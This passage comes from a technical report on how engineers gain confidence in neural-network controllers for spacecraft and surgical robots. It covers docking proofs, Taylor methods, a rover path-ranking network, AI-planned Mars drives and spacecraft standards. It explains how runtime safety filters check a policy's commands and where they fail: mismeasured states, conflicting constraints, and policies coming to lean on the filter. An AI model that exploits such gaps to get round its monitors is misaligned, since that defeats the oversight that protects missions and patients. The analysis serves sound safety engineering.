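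The "composed" version builds up the region in stages. For example, one policy and certificate handle starts within 3 m of the chief. A second pair handles starts within 5 m, but only has to reach a state that the inner certificate already covers. A simple onboard program then switches from the outer policy to the inner one.

Each attempt ran on a machine with eight processor cores and had a 12-hour limit. The table shows how many of five attempts succeeded and the average time of the successful ones. For composed certificates, the count refers to the last stage, and the time also includes the fastest attempt at each earlier stage.

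| Start region (each axis) | Ordinary | Filtered | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5, 3.0 hours | 5 of 5, 1.4 hours | – |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.9 hours | – |
| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, 1.8 hours | 5 of 5, 2.6 hours (2 stages) |
| ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.8 hours (2 stages) |
| ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 2.7 hours (3 stages) |
| ±11 m | – | – | 5 of 5, 7.7 hours (5 stages) |

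The fastest proof for ±11 m took 5.7 hours. Counting only the fastest attempts somewhat understates the computing time that composition needed. The first of its five stages covers ±3 m, where three of five attempts had failed, and nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed. But a team with five machines could run the attempts in parallel and get similar times.

The original task started 150 m away. A square of ±11 m covers less than 1% of the area within that distance, and it is unclear how long the rest would take. With each 2 m extension, the best total time grew by 44 minutes (±5 to ±7 m), 63 minutes (±7 to ±9 m) and 129 minutes (±9 to ±11 m). If every further stage took 129 minutes, the 70 stages needed to reach 150 m would take about six days, which would be practical for any space project. If each stage instead took twice as long as the one before, just ten more would take about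 six months. Three increments, each based on the best of a few very uneven attempts, are not enough to tell which estimate is closer.

These times also date from 2024, and verifiers have improved since then. Repeating the docking study would probably be faster now, although retraining would still add time.

### What the docking proof covers

The closed-loop proof has no time horizon and covers every position in the starting square, but only with the deputy starting at rest. A craft arriving from a longer approach will be moving, so it falls outside the starting region. The proof still applies to that craft if $V$ is at most 1 in its arrival state. Mission software could evaluate the certificate $V$ for that state, which takes one run of a very small network, and hand over to the learned policy only if the value is at most 1.

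The proof guarantees that the deputy docks eventually, but it sets only a loose limit on how long that takes. Each step has to lower $V$ by only a ten-millionth, so the conditions allow up to 10 million steps for every unit that $V$ can fall. At one step per second, that is nearly four months. Such a delay is unlikely, since most of the policies that learned to dock in simulation averaged about 50 to 60 steps, but the proof doesn't exclude it. Mission planners would also want a deadline and a limit on fuel.

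The small margins also leave little room for rounding error. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about a ten-millionth apart, so a 32-bit calculation could hardly detect the required decrease. Training aimed for a decrease a thousand times larger at the sampled states, and the true margin is probably much wider than the proven one in most places. A project would do better to verify the wider margin, if possible.

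Finally, the proof assumes that the policy receives the exact state and that the thrusters deliver exactly the force it commands. The proof doesn't cover a thruster that delivers 95% of the commanded force, or a camera measurement of distance that is off by a few centimetres. Researchers could add such errors to the conditions, but the verifier would then have more inputs to search.

### The Air Force program's judgement

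The docking proof came from a partnership between Stanford researchers and the Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS program, whose team wanted to know whether it could verify a policy directly instead of relying on a monitor during operation. Hobbs and colleagues, who led and worked on the program, call the proof a state-of-the-art achievement. They also say it shows the limits of current approaches, which suit systems with small observation and action spaces and relatively simple dynamics.

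The rest of the team's program supports this judgement. The team eventually trained policies that inspect another satellite while controlling both position and attitude, and others that coordinate several satellites. Rotation makes the equations nonlinear and adds at least six state variables. The team's safety rules include ones on battery charge, temperature and keeping sensitive sensors away from the Sun, but the docking proof covers only the speed limit and the boundary of the permitted area.

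The docking task has linear physics and four state variables, so engineers can design a controller without a neural network and analyse it with classical methods, although the speed limit and limited thrust complicate this. A network is more attractive for inspecting a tumbling satellite in changing sunlight, but proof methods can't yet handle that task. Demand for verified docking policies may therefore be lacking at least partly because there is little demand for learned ones.

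### A larger network and a weaker property

A docking study from September 2026 keeps the network large and proves less about it. Wang and colleagues, whose certificates for deep networks appeared earlier, took the physics from an ARCH-COMP benchmark and designed a new controller for it. A conventional controller multiplies the state by fixed numbers to get a thrust, and a neural network adds a bounded correction:

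$$\text{commanded thrust} = Kx + \text{network}(x)$$

The network has two hidden layers of 256 tanh units, the same widths as the Air Force policy that Mandal and colleagues had to shrink. The analysis also allows for an error of up to 5% in each thruster's force and an arbitrary disturbance to the thrust.

The property limits how much such disturbances can affect the motion. Suppose the deputy flies twice from the same start, but in the second flight a leaking valve pushes it with a steady 0.1 newtons. With a proven gain of 1.15, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two flights is at most 0.115, combining position differences in metres and velocity differences in metres per second. A smaller proven gain would lower this limit.

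| Method | Proven gain |
|---|---|
| Full certificate, which keeps every layer of the network | 1.15 |
| Reduced certificate, best version | 1.23 |
| Small-gain test, best version | 1.79 |
| Small-gain test, worst version | 2.10 |

The reduced certificate loses little here, but a network with only two hidden layers doesn't need it, since the full certificate was also feasible. The reduced certificate's advantage appears on invented test systems with much deeper networks. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the full certificate ran out of memory at 80 layers of 50 units, while some versions of the reduced one handled 5,000 layers within an hour. Those 5,000 layers contain 250,000 units, far more than a verifier could handle by splitting ReLUs. The hour covers confirming one value of the gain and excludes the search for the best value. Wang and colleagues report no computing time for docking.

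A low gain doesn't show that the deputy docks. The certificate also implies that any two flights without disturbances end up moving together, but the constants in the network can shift the point where they come to rest, so someone still has to show that this point is the docking port. The property doesn't include the speed limit. The model also omits the cap on thrust that the 2024 proof included, so when the deputy is far from the chief, the modeled thrust may exceed what a small satellite can produce.

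The result is still useful because it holds for imperfect thrusters, unlike the earlier proof. The design also relies mainly on a conventional controller, which engineers already know how to analyse, and uses the network for corrections. A flight project may find this easier to accept than a policy that consists only of trained weights.

### Taylor polynomials at the European Space Agency

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), by the European Space Agency's Advanced Concepts Team, describes the agency's project on verifying networks that steer spacecraft. The project computes a continuous description of the motion, because simulating many random starts leaves gaps between the sampled states.

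Evans and Armellin (2026), at the University of Auckland, explain the same combination of techniques in detail in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*. It works as follows:

1. They insert the network into the equations of motion, so that the starting state alone determines the whole flight.
2. They write the starting state as a reference point plus an unknown deviation, and carry this deviation through the numerical integration as a symbol. The outcome is a polynomial that approximates the later state for every start near the reference point.
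3. They convert this into a polynomial for an event, such as the moment of closest approach. A fixed time would often be the wrong thing to examine, since flights from different starts take different times to arrive.
4. Where the polynomial isn't accurate enough, a program splits the starting region and computes a new polynomial for each piece.
5. They bound each polynomial with interval arithmetic and widen the bounds by an allowance for the error.

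An invented example shows the last step. Suppose that for deviations $\delta$ between −1 and 1, the closest approach in metres is

$$5 + 2\delta - 0.5\,\delta^2, \quad\text{with an error of at most } 0.1$$

The middle term is at least −2 and the last at least −0.5, so the craft always stays at least 5 − 2 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 2.4 m away. If the rule is to stay more than 2 m away, every start in this piece is safe.

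With this method, splitting increases accuracy faster than it adds work, but only once the pieces are small enough for the polynomials to fit well. For a polynomial of order $k$, halving the width of a piece divides the error bound by $2^{k+1}$, which is 64 for order five, while halving the range of all four docking variables makes 16 pieces. The number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

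Like Taylor models, the method needs a smooth network, so it rules out ReLUs. Mandal and colleagues had to replace smooth units with ReLUs to suit their verifier, and a team using Taylor polynomials would have to do the reverse. Engineers who want a proof therefore have to choose a verification method before they design the network, or be prepared to retrain it.

The output is a proof only if the allowance for error exceeds the true error everywhere in the piece and also covers the errors of the numerical integration. ESA describes the allowance as an overestimate, but if it is only a good estimate, the result is strong evidence rather than formal verification.

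Evans and Armellin apply the method to relative motion in a plane, as in docking, and to a transfer from Earth to Mars. The transfer is an important test because it doesn't rely on the linear equations that simplify short-range docking.

### The studies side by side

| Study | State variables | Network | Start and horizon | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | 4 | Five policies, each with 2 layers of 20 ReLUs | At rest within ±11 m, no time limit | Docks and keeps to the speed limit | 5.7 hours at best, 7.7 on average |
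| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 2 layers of 256 tanh units, added to a conventional controller | Any start, no time limit | Thrust disturbances have a limited effect | Not given for docking |
| ESA | Not given | Not given | A chosen region, up to a chosen event | Limits on the event, such as closest approach | Not given |

The network in the middle row has over a hundred times as many weights as one of the policies above it, but this ratio isn't a reliable measure of how much verification improved in two years, because the property is different and a conventional controller handles part of the control task. For safe arrival, the property that matters most for a mission, the largest verified policy in the table has 40 ReLUs.

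### No proof found from JPL

None of these proofs comes from JPL. A search of a large preprint archive for JPL's work on formal proofs about learned components returned nine papers, including the STARS paper, but none was identifiably from JPL. This is weak evidence that JPL has done no such work, because one search can miss papers and this one did not cover JPL's website or NASA's report server. JPL may also have done such work without publishing it.

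The Remote Agent and the Perseverance planner, the earlier examples of JPL's interest in formal methods, are hand-written programs. The docking results would be of limited help with a rover's camera networks anyway, because these have many thousands of inputs instead of four.

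## Practice: how spacecraft and surgical projects gain confidence without proof

Engineers who use a neural network without formally verifying it often leave the final decision to something else, such as a conventional program, a simulation or a person. JPL's work on Mars rovers includes examples of all three.

### What JPL asks of autonomous software

In *Assurance of Resilient Autonomy* (2022), Feather, Havelund and colleagues at JPL surveyed how engineers verify autonomous systems. The survey covered current practice on spacecraft missions, static verification (analysing a program without running it), dynamic verification (testing) and supporting tools. Their poster on the project doesn't include the findings, so it doesn't show how often JPL missions use proofs. They explain that flight projects adopt autonomy only if they trust it, which means being confident that it won't harm the spacecraft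 and will help the mission meet its objectives.

Their example was a spacecraft, controlled by a JPL planning program called MEXEC, that studies a small body before landing on it. They tried three ways of organising its tasks: a fixed schedule, a simple planner like the one on the Perseverance rover, and a repeating loop. Engineers can read and question a task plan line by line, which they can't do with a network's weights.

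*Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework* (Mandrake, Doran and colleagues, 2022) covers AI more broadly, including machine learning. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises US space programs, had written general guidance on building, assessing and controlling AI. With JPL, it applied the guidance to two projects: a suite of algorithms for a rover, and a set of instruments and software meant to look for life on an icy moon. The team also interviewed JPL staff about what they would need to trust such systems. They present the guidance as a way to lower the barrier to using AI, so they see trust as something good engineering practice can build.

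JPL has already put a good deal of autonomy on Mars without a neural network. Perseverance's onboard planner makes scheduling decisions on the spot to save time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). It has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10% since late 2023, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). A learned component has to offer more than such programs already do.

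### MLNav: a network that only sorts the list

Path planning for rovers is a task where a network might help. When Perseverance drives itself, a program called ENav repeats the following steps:

1. It builds a height map of the ground ahead from stereo camera images.
2. It lists 1,694 candidate paths, each about 6 m long. A path is one of 14 turns on the spot followed by two arcs, with 11 choices for each arc.
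3. It sorts the paths by the estimated time to the goal, with a penalty for rough ground.
4. It works down the list and runs a program called ACE, which calculates whether the rover would clear the terrain.
5. It picks the best path among those that passed.

ACE runs once for every 25 cm of a path, so a full path needs 24 checks. Each check takes about 12 milliseconds on a processor similar to Perseverance's. On difficult ground, the fastest paths often fail these checks, and the rover may have to stop while ENav searches further down the list.

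In *MLNav*, Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues at JPL and Caltech (2022) trained a network to predict ACE's results from the height map. For every point on the map, the network estimates the probability of a collision at each of eight headings. The planner uses these estimates to rank promising paths higher, but ACE must still approve a path before the rover drives it. If the network makes a mistake, the planner may waste time or choose a slower path, but it can't choose one that ACE has rejected.

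Daftry and colleagues chose this design because they consider a mathematical guarantee of correct behaviour strictly necessary for planning a rover's path, and learned methods lack one. They didn't try to supply one for their network, which takes up 130 MB, or roughly 32 million weights if each takes four bytes. It was 95.1% accurate on maps it hadn't been trained on. An error rate of about 5% is good enough because the network only sorts a list, but it would be unacceptable in a program that made the final decision on safety.

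MLNav was tested only in simulation, on 1,500 artificial terrains and on reconstructions of two real drives. The table gives the average number of ACE checks per planning step.

| Terrain | Minimum number of checks | ENav | MLNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, artificial | 275 | 275 | 262 |
| Difficult, artificial | 275 | 377 | 283 |
| Easy, artificial | None | 74 | 39 |
| Difficult, artificial | None | 216 | 90 |
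| Real drive, Martian day 122 | Apparently none for MLNav only | 284 | 42.7 |
| Real drive, Martian day 178 | Apparently none for MLNav only | 271 | 28.3 |

Daftry and colleagues claim a tenfold reduction in checks on real Martian terrain, but part of this seems to come from a change of settings. ENav normally runs at least 275 checks, even if it finds a safe path sooner. For the real drives, MLNav ran without this minimum, while ENav apparently kept it. When neither program had a minimum, the network roughly halved the number of checks on easy ground and cut it by 58% on difficult ground.

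The minimum also improves safety by giving the planner a chance to find a better path than one that passes ACE with a poor score. Without it, the rover would take the first path that passes, and the network largely determines which path comes first. The network would then have some influence on risk, although ACE would still limit that risk.

Simulated runs failed because the rover ran out of time or found no path, not because it broke a safety rule. When the researchers used the saved computation to consider a more varied set of paths, the success rate on difficult terrain rose to 78.8%, compared with 69.9% for ENav. The network provided this benefit although nobody has proved anything about it.

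The safety of the chosen path depends on ACE and the height map. If the cameras mismeasure a rock's height, ACE may accept a path that hits it. A clearance check also assesses only the shape of the ground, so it wouldn't show that a smooth patch is loose sand. But ENav has these weaknesses too, and a proof about the network would not remove them.

### Rover drives planned with generative AI

In December 2025, JPL used a far more general AI model, Anthropic's Claude, to plan routes for the real rover. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December. Claude studied images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human planners normally choose these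 waypoints.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

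JPL announced that the model created the route without input from human route planners, but Anthropic reported that JPL engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, photographs from the ground showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images the model had used, so the drivers split the route into shorter segments there. As the model's maker, Anthropic had little reason to invent these corrections. Extra care around sand was also sensible, since NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Between waypoints, Perseverance's own navigation program could still steer the rover around obstacles.

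The 500,000 variables are quantities the engineers examined, not situations they simulated. They didn't need to simulate many situations because they only had to know that these two routes were safe, not every route the model might have produced. Checking one output is far easier than proving something about every output. Engineers can take hours to check a route, but they have no time to review each command from a policy that fires thrusters every second.

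### A network that points a satellite

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a network did make such decisions in orbit. The work comes from the Aerospace Corporation, with partners at the University of Dayton Research Institute, Texas A&M University and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The University of Würzburg had run a similar test earlier, using a trained network to control a satellite's attitude.

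Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which engineers don't trust autonomous systems because the systems haven't been tested enough, and projects don't test them extensively because engineers don't trust them. They say conventional checks don't solve this because those checks mostly establish that software runs correctly on the flight hardware. The checks often use recorded data, so the autonomous system's decisions never affect what happens next.

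Kerianne Hobbs and colleagues reject formal verification as impractical for complex spacecraft control because existing methods handle only small state spaces and short periods. Hobbs knows these methods well, having directed the Air Force program behind the docking proof and co-written one of the papers about that work. The objection about short periods applies to most reachable-set methods, but not to the docking certificate, which has no time limit. The objection about small state spaces is stronger, since a turning satellite has nonlinear dynamics.

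A narrower proof may have been possible. Hobbs and colleagues say that networks for this kind of control typically have two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units, and verifiers can prove many single-step properties of networks in that range. One is that the network never commands a direction within 45 degrees of the Sun. But proving this wouldn't guarantee that the sensor stays away from the Sun. If two directions are each 50 degrees from the Sun, on opposite sides of it, the shortest turn between them passes straight across it.

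The satellite was a 6U CubeSat, about the size of a large shoebox. The network had to point a sensor in a chosen direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The network issued attitude waypoints, and the satellite's ordinary control system carried them out. A mistake could have disturbed the satellite's power supply or radio link, but these risks are easier to manage than a wrong thruster firing near another craft.

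| Stage | What was real | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing except the network | Thousands |
| More detailed simulation | Nothing except the network | Not given |
| Processor test | The flight processor, connected to a simulator | 10 |
| Hardware test | The processor and a twin of the satellite's attitude control board | 8 |
| Flight | Everything | Not given |

The processor tests revealed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and that there was an error in how the waypoint commands were calculated. A proof about the network alone would not have found the first problem, because it depends on how quickly the satellite settles. It might also have missed the second, if the error was in the surrounding code. By the $3/n$ rule, 18 tests on hardware are far too few to demonstrate a low failure rate, but they were useful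 because they ran the network with equipment that the simple simulations left out.

### Losing the target to avoid the Sun

In orbit, the network kept the sensor pointed at its target until the Sun came close, then turned it away. The sensor stayed more than 45 degrees from the Sun throughout, but at about 1,250 seconds the satellite stopped meeting its other requirement, to point within 30 degrees of the target.

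This was probably a conflict between the requirements and not a fault in the network. If the Sun is $\theta$ degrees from the target, and $\theta$ is less than 45, the closest the sensor can safely point to the target is

$$45 - \theta \text{ degrees}$$

Staying within 30 degrees of the target requires $\theta$ to be at least 15 degrees. If the Sun is closer than that, no controller can meet both requirements. A verifier checking both requirements for every position of the Sun would therefore have returned a counterexample, however good the network was.

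Hobbs and colleagues also tested a "watchdog", a statistical model that uses the values inside the network as it runs to estimate how likely the network is to meet both requirements. They had fitted the watchdog to simulated flights. On the flight data, its estimate began to fall clearly at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite lost its target. A second score stayed low, indicating that the situation resembled those in the simulations.

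A six-minute warning is useful, but one event doesn't show how often the watchdog raises false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues describe evaluating the watchdog on mission data, but it may not have run on board. The event was also easy to foresee, because in low orbit the Sun's direction relative to the orbit changes regularly, by up to about 4 degrees a minute. A few lines of conventional code could probably have given the same warning. A failure that nobody could calculate in advance would be a better test.

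The ground tests matched the flight closely. Attitude usually differed by less than 5 degrees, and the largest differences came just after big turns. But Hobbs and colleagues made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The match shows that their simulators describe the satellite well, but they could not have predicted this flight as accurately beforehand.

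Their approach also includes a safety filter that corrects dangerous commands in flight. They leave its results to later work, so the paper doesn't show how much the filter contributed to safety in orbit.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

Such a filter is a form of runtime assurance, a monitor that checks each action during operation and replaces or corrects unsafe ones. Spacecraft already have a crude version in "safe mode", which points the solar panels at the Sun and tries to contact the ground after a fault. Safe mode protects the craft but interrupts the mission. In the STARS program, Hobbs and colleagues wanted a filter that would intervene less drastically. At each control step, it works as follows:

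1. The sensors and navigation software estimate the state of the craft.
2. The policy proposes a command.
3. The filter checks the command against every safety constraint.
4. If the command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.
5. If not, the filter either switches to a backup controller or finds the safe command closest to the proposed one.

The docking speed limit shows how the filter can find the closest safe command. With distance $r$ and speed $v$ as before, the remaining room below the limit is

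$$h = 0.2 + 2nr - v$$

The craft is within the limit as long as $h$ isn't negative. The filter allows $h$ to shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to what is left:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

Here $\gamma$ is a positive constant that engineers choose. For a craft heading straight for its target with acceleration $a$ towards it, and without the small orbital forces, this becomes

$$a \le \gamma h - 2nv$$

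With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second and the 12 kg craft 10 m from its target, the filter would allow the following thrust:

| Speed | Room below the limit | Largest thrust towards the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 0.72 N |
| 0.20 m/s | 0.02 m/s | 0.12 N |
| 0.22 m/s (at the limit) | 0 | −0.005 N (slight braking) |

If the policy outputs the full 1 N at 0.20 m/s, the filter reduces the force to 0.12 N. It leaves braking commands unchanged.

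Whatever the policy outputs, $h$ can't become negative. The proof is the same as for the skull-base surgery algorithm, with $h$ in place of the tool's distance from the boundary. It doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it avoids the growth in computation that makes large networks hard to verify.

Hobbs and colleagues count 14 constraints in STARS and list 11 kinds. They include a safe distance from other craft, a path that avoids collision even if the thrusters lose power, contact with the ground, and limits on temperature, rotation rate and fuel. The filter enforces most constraints together by solving one optimisation problem:

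$$\text{minimise } \lVert u_{\text{policy}} - u \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_i \ge -\alpha(h_i) \;\text{ for every constraint } i$$

The function $\alpha$ serves the same purpose as multiplying by $\gamma$. Some constraints, such as total fuel use, don't fit this form, so a separate filter enforces them by switching to a backup controller. Most versions of the filter that the team tested took well under 2 milliseconds per step on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, fast enough for ten commands a second.

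### What the filter leaves unproved

The filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimated state. Suppose the craft is 10 m from its target and moving at 0.23 m/s, which is over the limit, but its sensors measure 0.20 m/s. The filter then allows 0.12 N of thrust towards the target. Engineers can subtract a margin for sensor error if they know how large the error can be. That limit is reasonable to set for a radar with a known accuracy, but harder to set for a perception network that estimates distance from a camera image. If the craft relies on such a network, there is still uncertainty about a neural network, now in the sensing instead of the policy, and the filter can't remove it.

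The team also built a filter that tolerates disturbances up to a known size. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, they flew drones that moved like satellites and fed their measured, noisy positions back to the policy and filter. The emulated satellites stayed on task and within their safety limits. This result is encouraging, but it does not prove that the system is safe.

A safe command must also exist at every moment. At the speed limit in the table, the craft needs only 0.005 N of braking and has 1 N available. With 14 constraints, it is less obvious that a safe command always exists. A satellite may have to turn its panels towards the Sun to charge its battery while keeping a sensor away from the Sun and an antenna towards Earth. The STARS interface lets operators rank the constraints and switch some off. This is practical, but the filter might violate a lower-ranked constraint to satisfy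 a higher-ranked one. A complete proof would have to show which constraints the filter can always satisfy together.

A filter that switches to a backup controller needs a safe state for that controller to bring the vehicle to. For satellites, Hobbs and colleagues describe a good option, an elliptical path around another craft that requires no fuel and never leads to a collision. A rover can usually stop. But a lander a few metres above the ground can't stop in mid-air or return to orbit, so its backup controller has to be able to land it.

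Finally, the filter doesn't make the policy good at its task. A policy that keeps outputting unsafe commands may never dock. The STARS team found that policies trained with a filter came to depend on it in risky situations unless training penalised interventions. The docking certificate's main advantage over a filter is that it covers arrival as well as safety.

In *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, Lin and Logsdon, interns at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, similarly propose combining formal methods, testing and runtime assurance. They consider complete specifications and exhaustive testing impractical, and warn that evidence about a model doesn't automatically apply to the whole system. A filter reduces that problem because the part that needs a proof is a few formulas that engineers wrote themselves.

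### SRT-H and newer surgical robots

Research on surgical robots has moved towards larger networks with camera input, which are the hardest kind to verify. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot to imitate recorded human demonstrations. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) describes a high-level policy that plans the task and a low-level policy that takes instructions in words and generates the robot's movements. Both are transformers, a type of network also used in language models.

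The robot was trained on 17 hours of video in which researchers removed gallbladders from animal cadavers, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*. Electronics360, a trade publication, reports that the robot then worked with "100% accuracy", though more slowly than a human surgeon. That figure is based on the eight trials described earlier. People gave the robot only routine help, so the results reflect its own performance.

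Work published in 2026 continues in the same direction:

- *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) compares several general-purpose policies on suture following, in which the robot assists a surgeon. It concludes that such assistance is feasible and clinically meaningful.
- *SurgVIL* (2026) uses openly available surgical videos to increase the amount of training data.
- *Surgical WAM* (2026) uses a "world-action model" so that a robot can learn from less data. Models of this kind generally predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do.

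These policies are far larger than any that researchers have proved safe. Ordinary vision transformers have about 5 million to several hundred million parameters, and OpenVLA, a general robot policy that this research builds on, has about 7 billion. The docking policies had 562 each. Even for transformers with around 70,000 parameters, the best verifier in the 2026 competition left more than a third of the properties unsettled. Computation is therefore a barrier to directly verifying the networks in SRT-H and its successors.

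Even with unlimited computing power, formal verification would face another barrier, because someone would still have to state which images show the duct the robot should cut and which show the bile duct it must leave alone.

Runtime assurance avoids the problem of network size but not this second problem. A filter could keep the instruments inside a fixed boundary, much as the skull-base algorithm does. To prevent a cut in the wrong duct, it would need the ducts' locations, which would probably come from another perception network. Stopping isn't always safe either, because if the robot stops with a vessel partly cut, the patient bleeds until a surgeon takes over.

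Unlike many docking manoeuvres, a gallbladder operation can be paused. The robot makes thousands of small movements, but only the clips and cuts are hard to undo. It could hold its position before each of these and wait for a surgeon to check the image and approve the action. Each check would take a few seconds and require no proof about the network. But the surgeon would have to keep paying attention, which may be difficult after the robot has been right a hundred times in a row.

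## Standards and regulators: whether proof is required or rewarded

The projects described so far relied on filters, simulators and human reviewers for confidence, which the applicable rules allow. None of the main standards, guidance documents or laws for spacecraft or surgical robots requires a proof about a neural network.

For European missions, the main guidance is the *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry set common standards. In the United States, NASA sets its software engineering requirements in directive NPR 7150.2D (2022), and its *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) adds duties for the people who check the software. Both apply to JPL only as far as its contract with NASA specifies. Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center wrote *Recommendations on Evidence and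 Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024) to advise the US aviation regulator on networks in aircraft, so it isn't a rule for spacecraft.

| Document | Proofs about a network | Where |
|---|---|---|
| ECSS handbook | Optional, case by case | Clause 6.4.3.1.3.6 |
| NASA engineering requirements | Absent, while tests are compulsory | Clauses 3.7.4 and 4.5.12 |
| NASA assurance standard | Absent, but formal tools are named for source code | Clause 4.4.2.37 |
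| Agogino and colleagues, on aircraft | Recommended as evidence | Sections 3.2.2 and 3.2.6 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Absent | – |
| IEC 80601-2-77, on surgical robots | Absent | – |
| IEC 62304, on medical software | Absent, while tests are compulsory | Clause 5.7.1 |
| EU AI Act | Absent, while tests are compulsory | Articles 9 and 15 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, on network robustness | Explained, but voluntary | Whole document |
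| DO-333, on aviation software | Credited, but written for conventional software | Whole document |

### European spacecraft: more credit for a filter than for a proof

ECSS lists formal methods as one of nine ways to test a trained model. The clause covers limits on a network's output, robustness to changes in its input, and the behaviour of a closed loop under disturbances. But ECSS warns that the methods require a strong background in algebra, may take more computing power than training did, and become difficult once the network is more than an academic example. It therefore recommends using them with care "until they are more widespread" and confirming the results by sampling.

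This is too pessimistic for small policies, since current verifiers can check many properties of an ACAS Xu network in seconds. The advice on sampling is reasonable because sampling can expose a fault in the verifier or a wrongly written property, even though it adds nothing to a correct proof.

ECSS also recommends weighing a proof against a "safety cage", its name for an architecture that monitors and limits what a network can do. A successful proof can make the extra monitoring unnecessary, and neither option is simpler by default. On this advice, the two compete on equal terms. But the handbook also takes over the usual criticality categories for space software, and these favour the cage:

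| Worst consequence of a failure | No backup | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major damage to the mission | C | D |

A backup here means hardware, other software or an operating procedure that compensates for the failure. Suppose a network steers an uncrewed satellite, and an error could lose the mission. Without a backup, the network is in category B. If engineers add a software filter that catches the error, the network drops to category C and the filter is in category B instead. This helps because the filter is only a few formulas, which are much easier to check to a high standard than a network. If the engineers prove the network safe instead of adding a filter, it stays in category B, because a proof isn't on the list of backups.

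The handbook excludes category A, so its guidance does not cover a network that could kill an astronaut and has no backup, however strong the proof.

### NASA: tests that a network passes too easily

NASA requires projects to verify "through test" every software requirement that relates to a hazard (clause 4.5.12), and a proof doesn't satisfy this wording. For safety-critical software, tests must also exercise every condition in every decision in the code (clause 3.7.4), much as they must for the most critical aircraft software. Proof has a small role where tests can't reach the required coverage, because projects may then analyse the remaining code instead (clause 4.5.10).

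These rules suit conventional programs, but a neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that the code reads. The code that runs a simple ReLU network needs only three nested loops (over layers, units and inputs) and one decision, whether a sum is positive. A single test in which one ReLU is on and another is off can exercise all of it. NASA also limits the complexity of safety-critical code to 15 on a scale that counts independent paths (clause 3.7.5). This code would score about 5, whether the network had 40 ReLUs or 40 million. A project could meet both requirements without learning anything about how the policy behaves. The separate tests of hazard-related requirements would have to find any dangerous behaviour.

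Clause 3.7.3 is more useful for networks. It requires safety-critical and mission-critical software to check its inputs and outputs, check certain conditions before executing a safety-critical command, and be able to put the system into a safe state. It also prohibits any single software action from starting an identified hazard. A project with a learned policy would have to build something like a runtime filter to comply, and once the filter works, the project has less reason to prove anything about the policy.

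A proof also adds work, because NASA requires projects to validate and accredit any analysis tools they use to qualify flight software (clause 4.5.6). A team would therefore have to show that a network verifier's verdicts are trustworthy before relying on it. The wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition show why this check matters.

NASA's assurance standard comes closest to requiring formal methods. Clause 4.4.2.37 requires independent reviewers to check source code with analysis tools, and it lists formal analysis tools among its examples. But the clause applies to code, so it doesn't cover a neural network's weights. Clause 4.4.2.46 also requires the reviewers to test every hazard-related requirement independently.

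Clause 2.2.5 lets projects ask for exceptions, so a team could substitute a proof for a required test if it supplies a rationale and a risk evaluation and the responsible authorities approve. Each team would have to argue for the substitution from scratch. The directive expires in March 2027, which gives NASA an early opportunity to add a general rule.

### Aviation: credit for proofs about ordinary code

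In aviation, developers can get credit for proof under DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software published in 2011. It lets them use formal analysis to meet some objectives that they would otherwise meet by review or testing. They must justify that their method is sound, and they must still run some tests on the actual hardware.

It is hard to extend this credit to a network. In conventional aircraft software, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and look for code that no requirement explains. Nobody can do this with individual weights. Agogino and colleagues call traceability from system requirements to a learned component a challenge. One approach they describe is to find patterns inside the network that correspond to a concept in the requirement, such as the presence of a runway. Engineers can then replace the concept with the pattern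 and give an ordinary verifier a statement of the form

$$\text{pattern for "runway ahead"} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{required output}$$

Even if the verifier proves this, someone still has to show that the pattern appears whenever there is a runway ahead. That step depends on test images, so the result combines proof and sampling.

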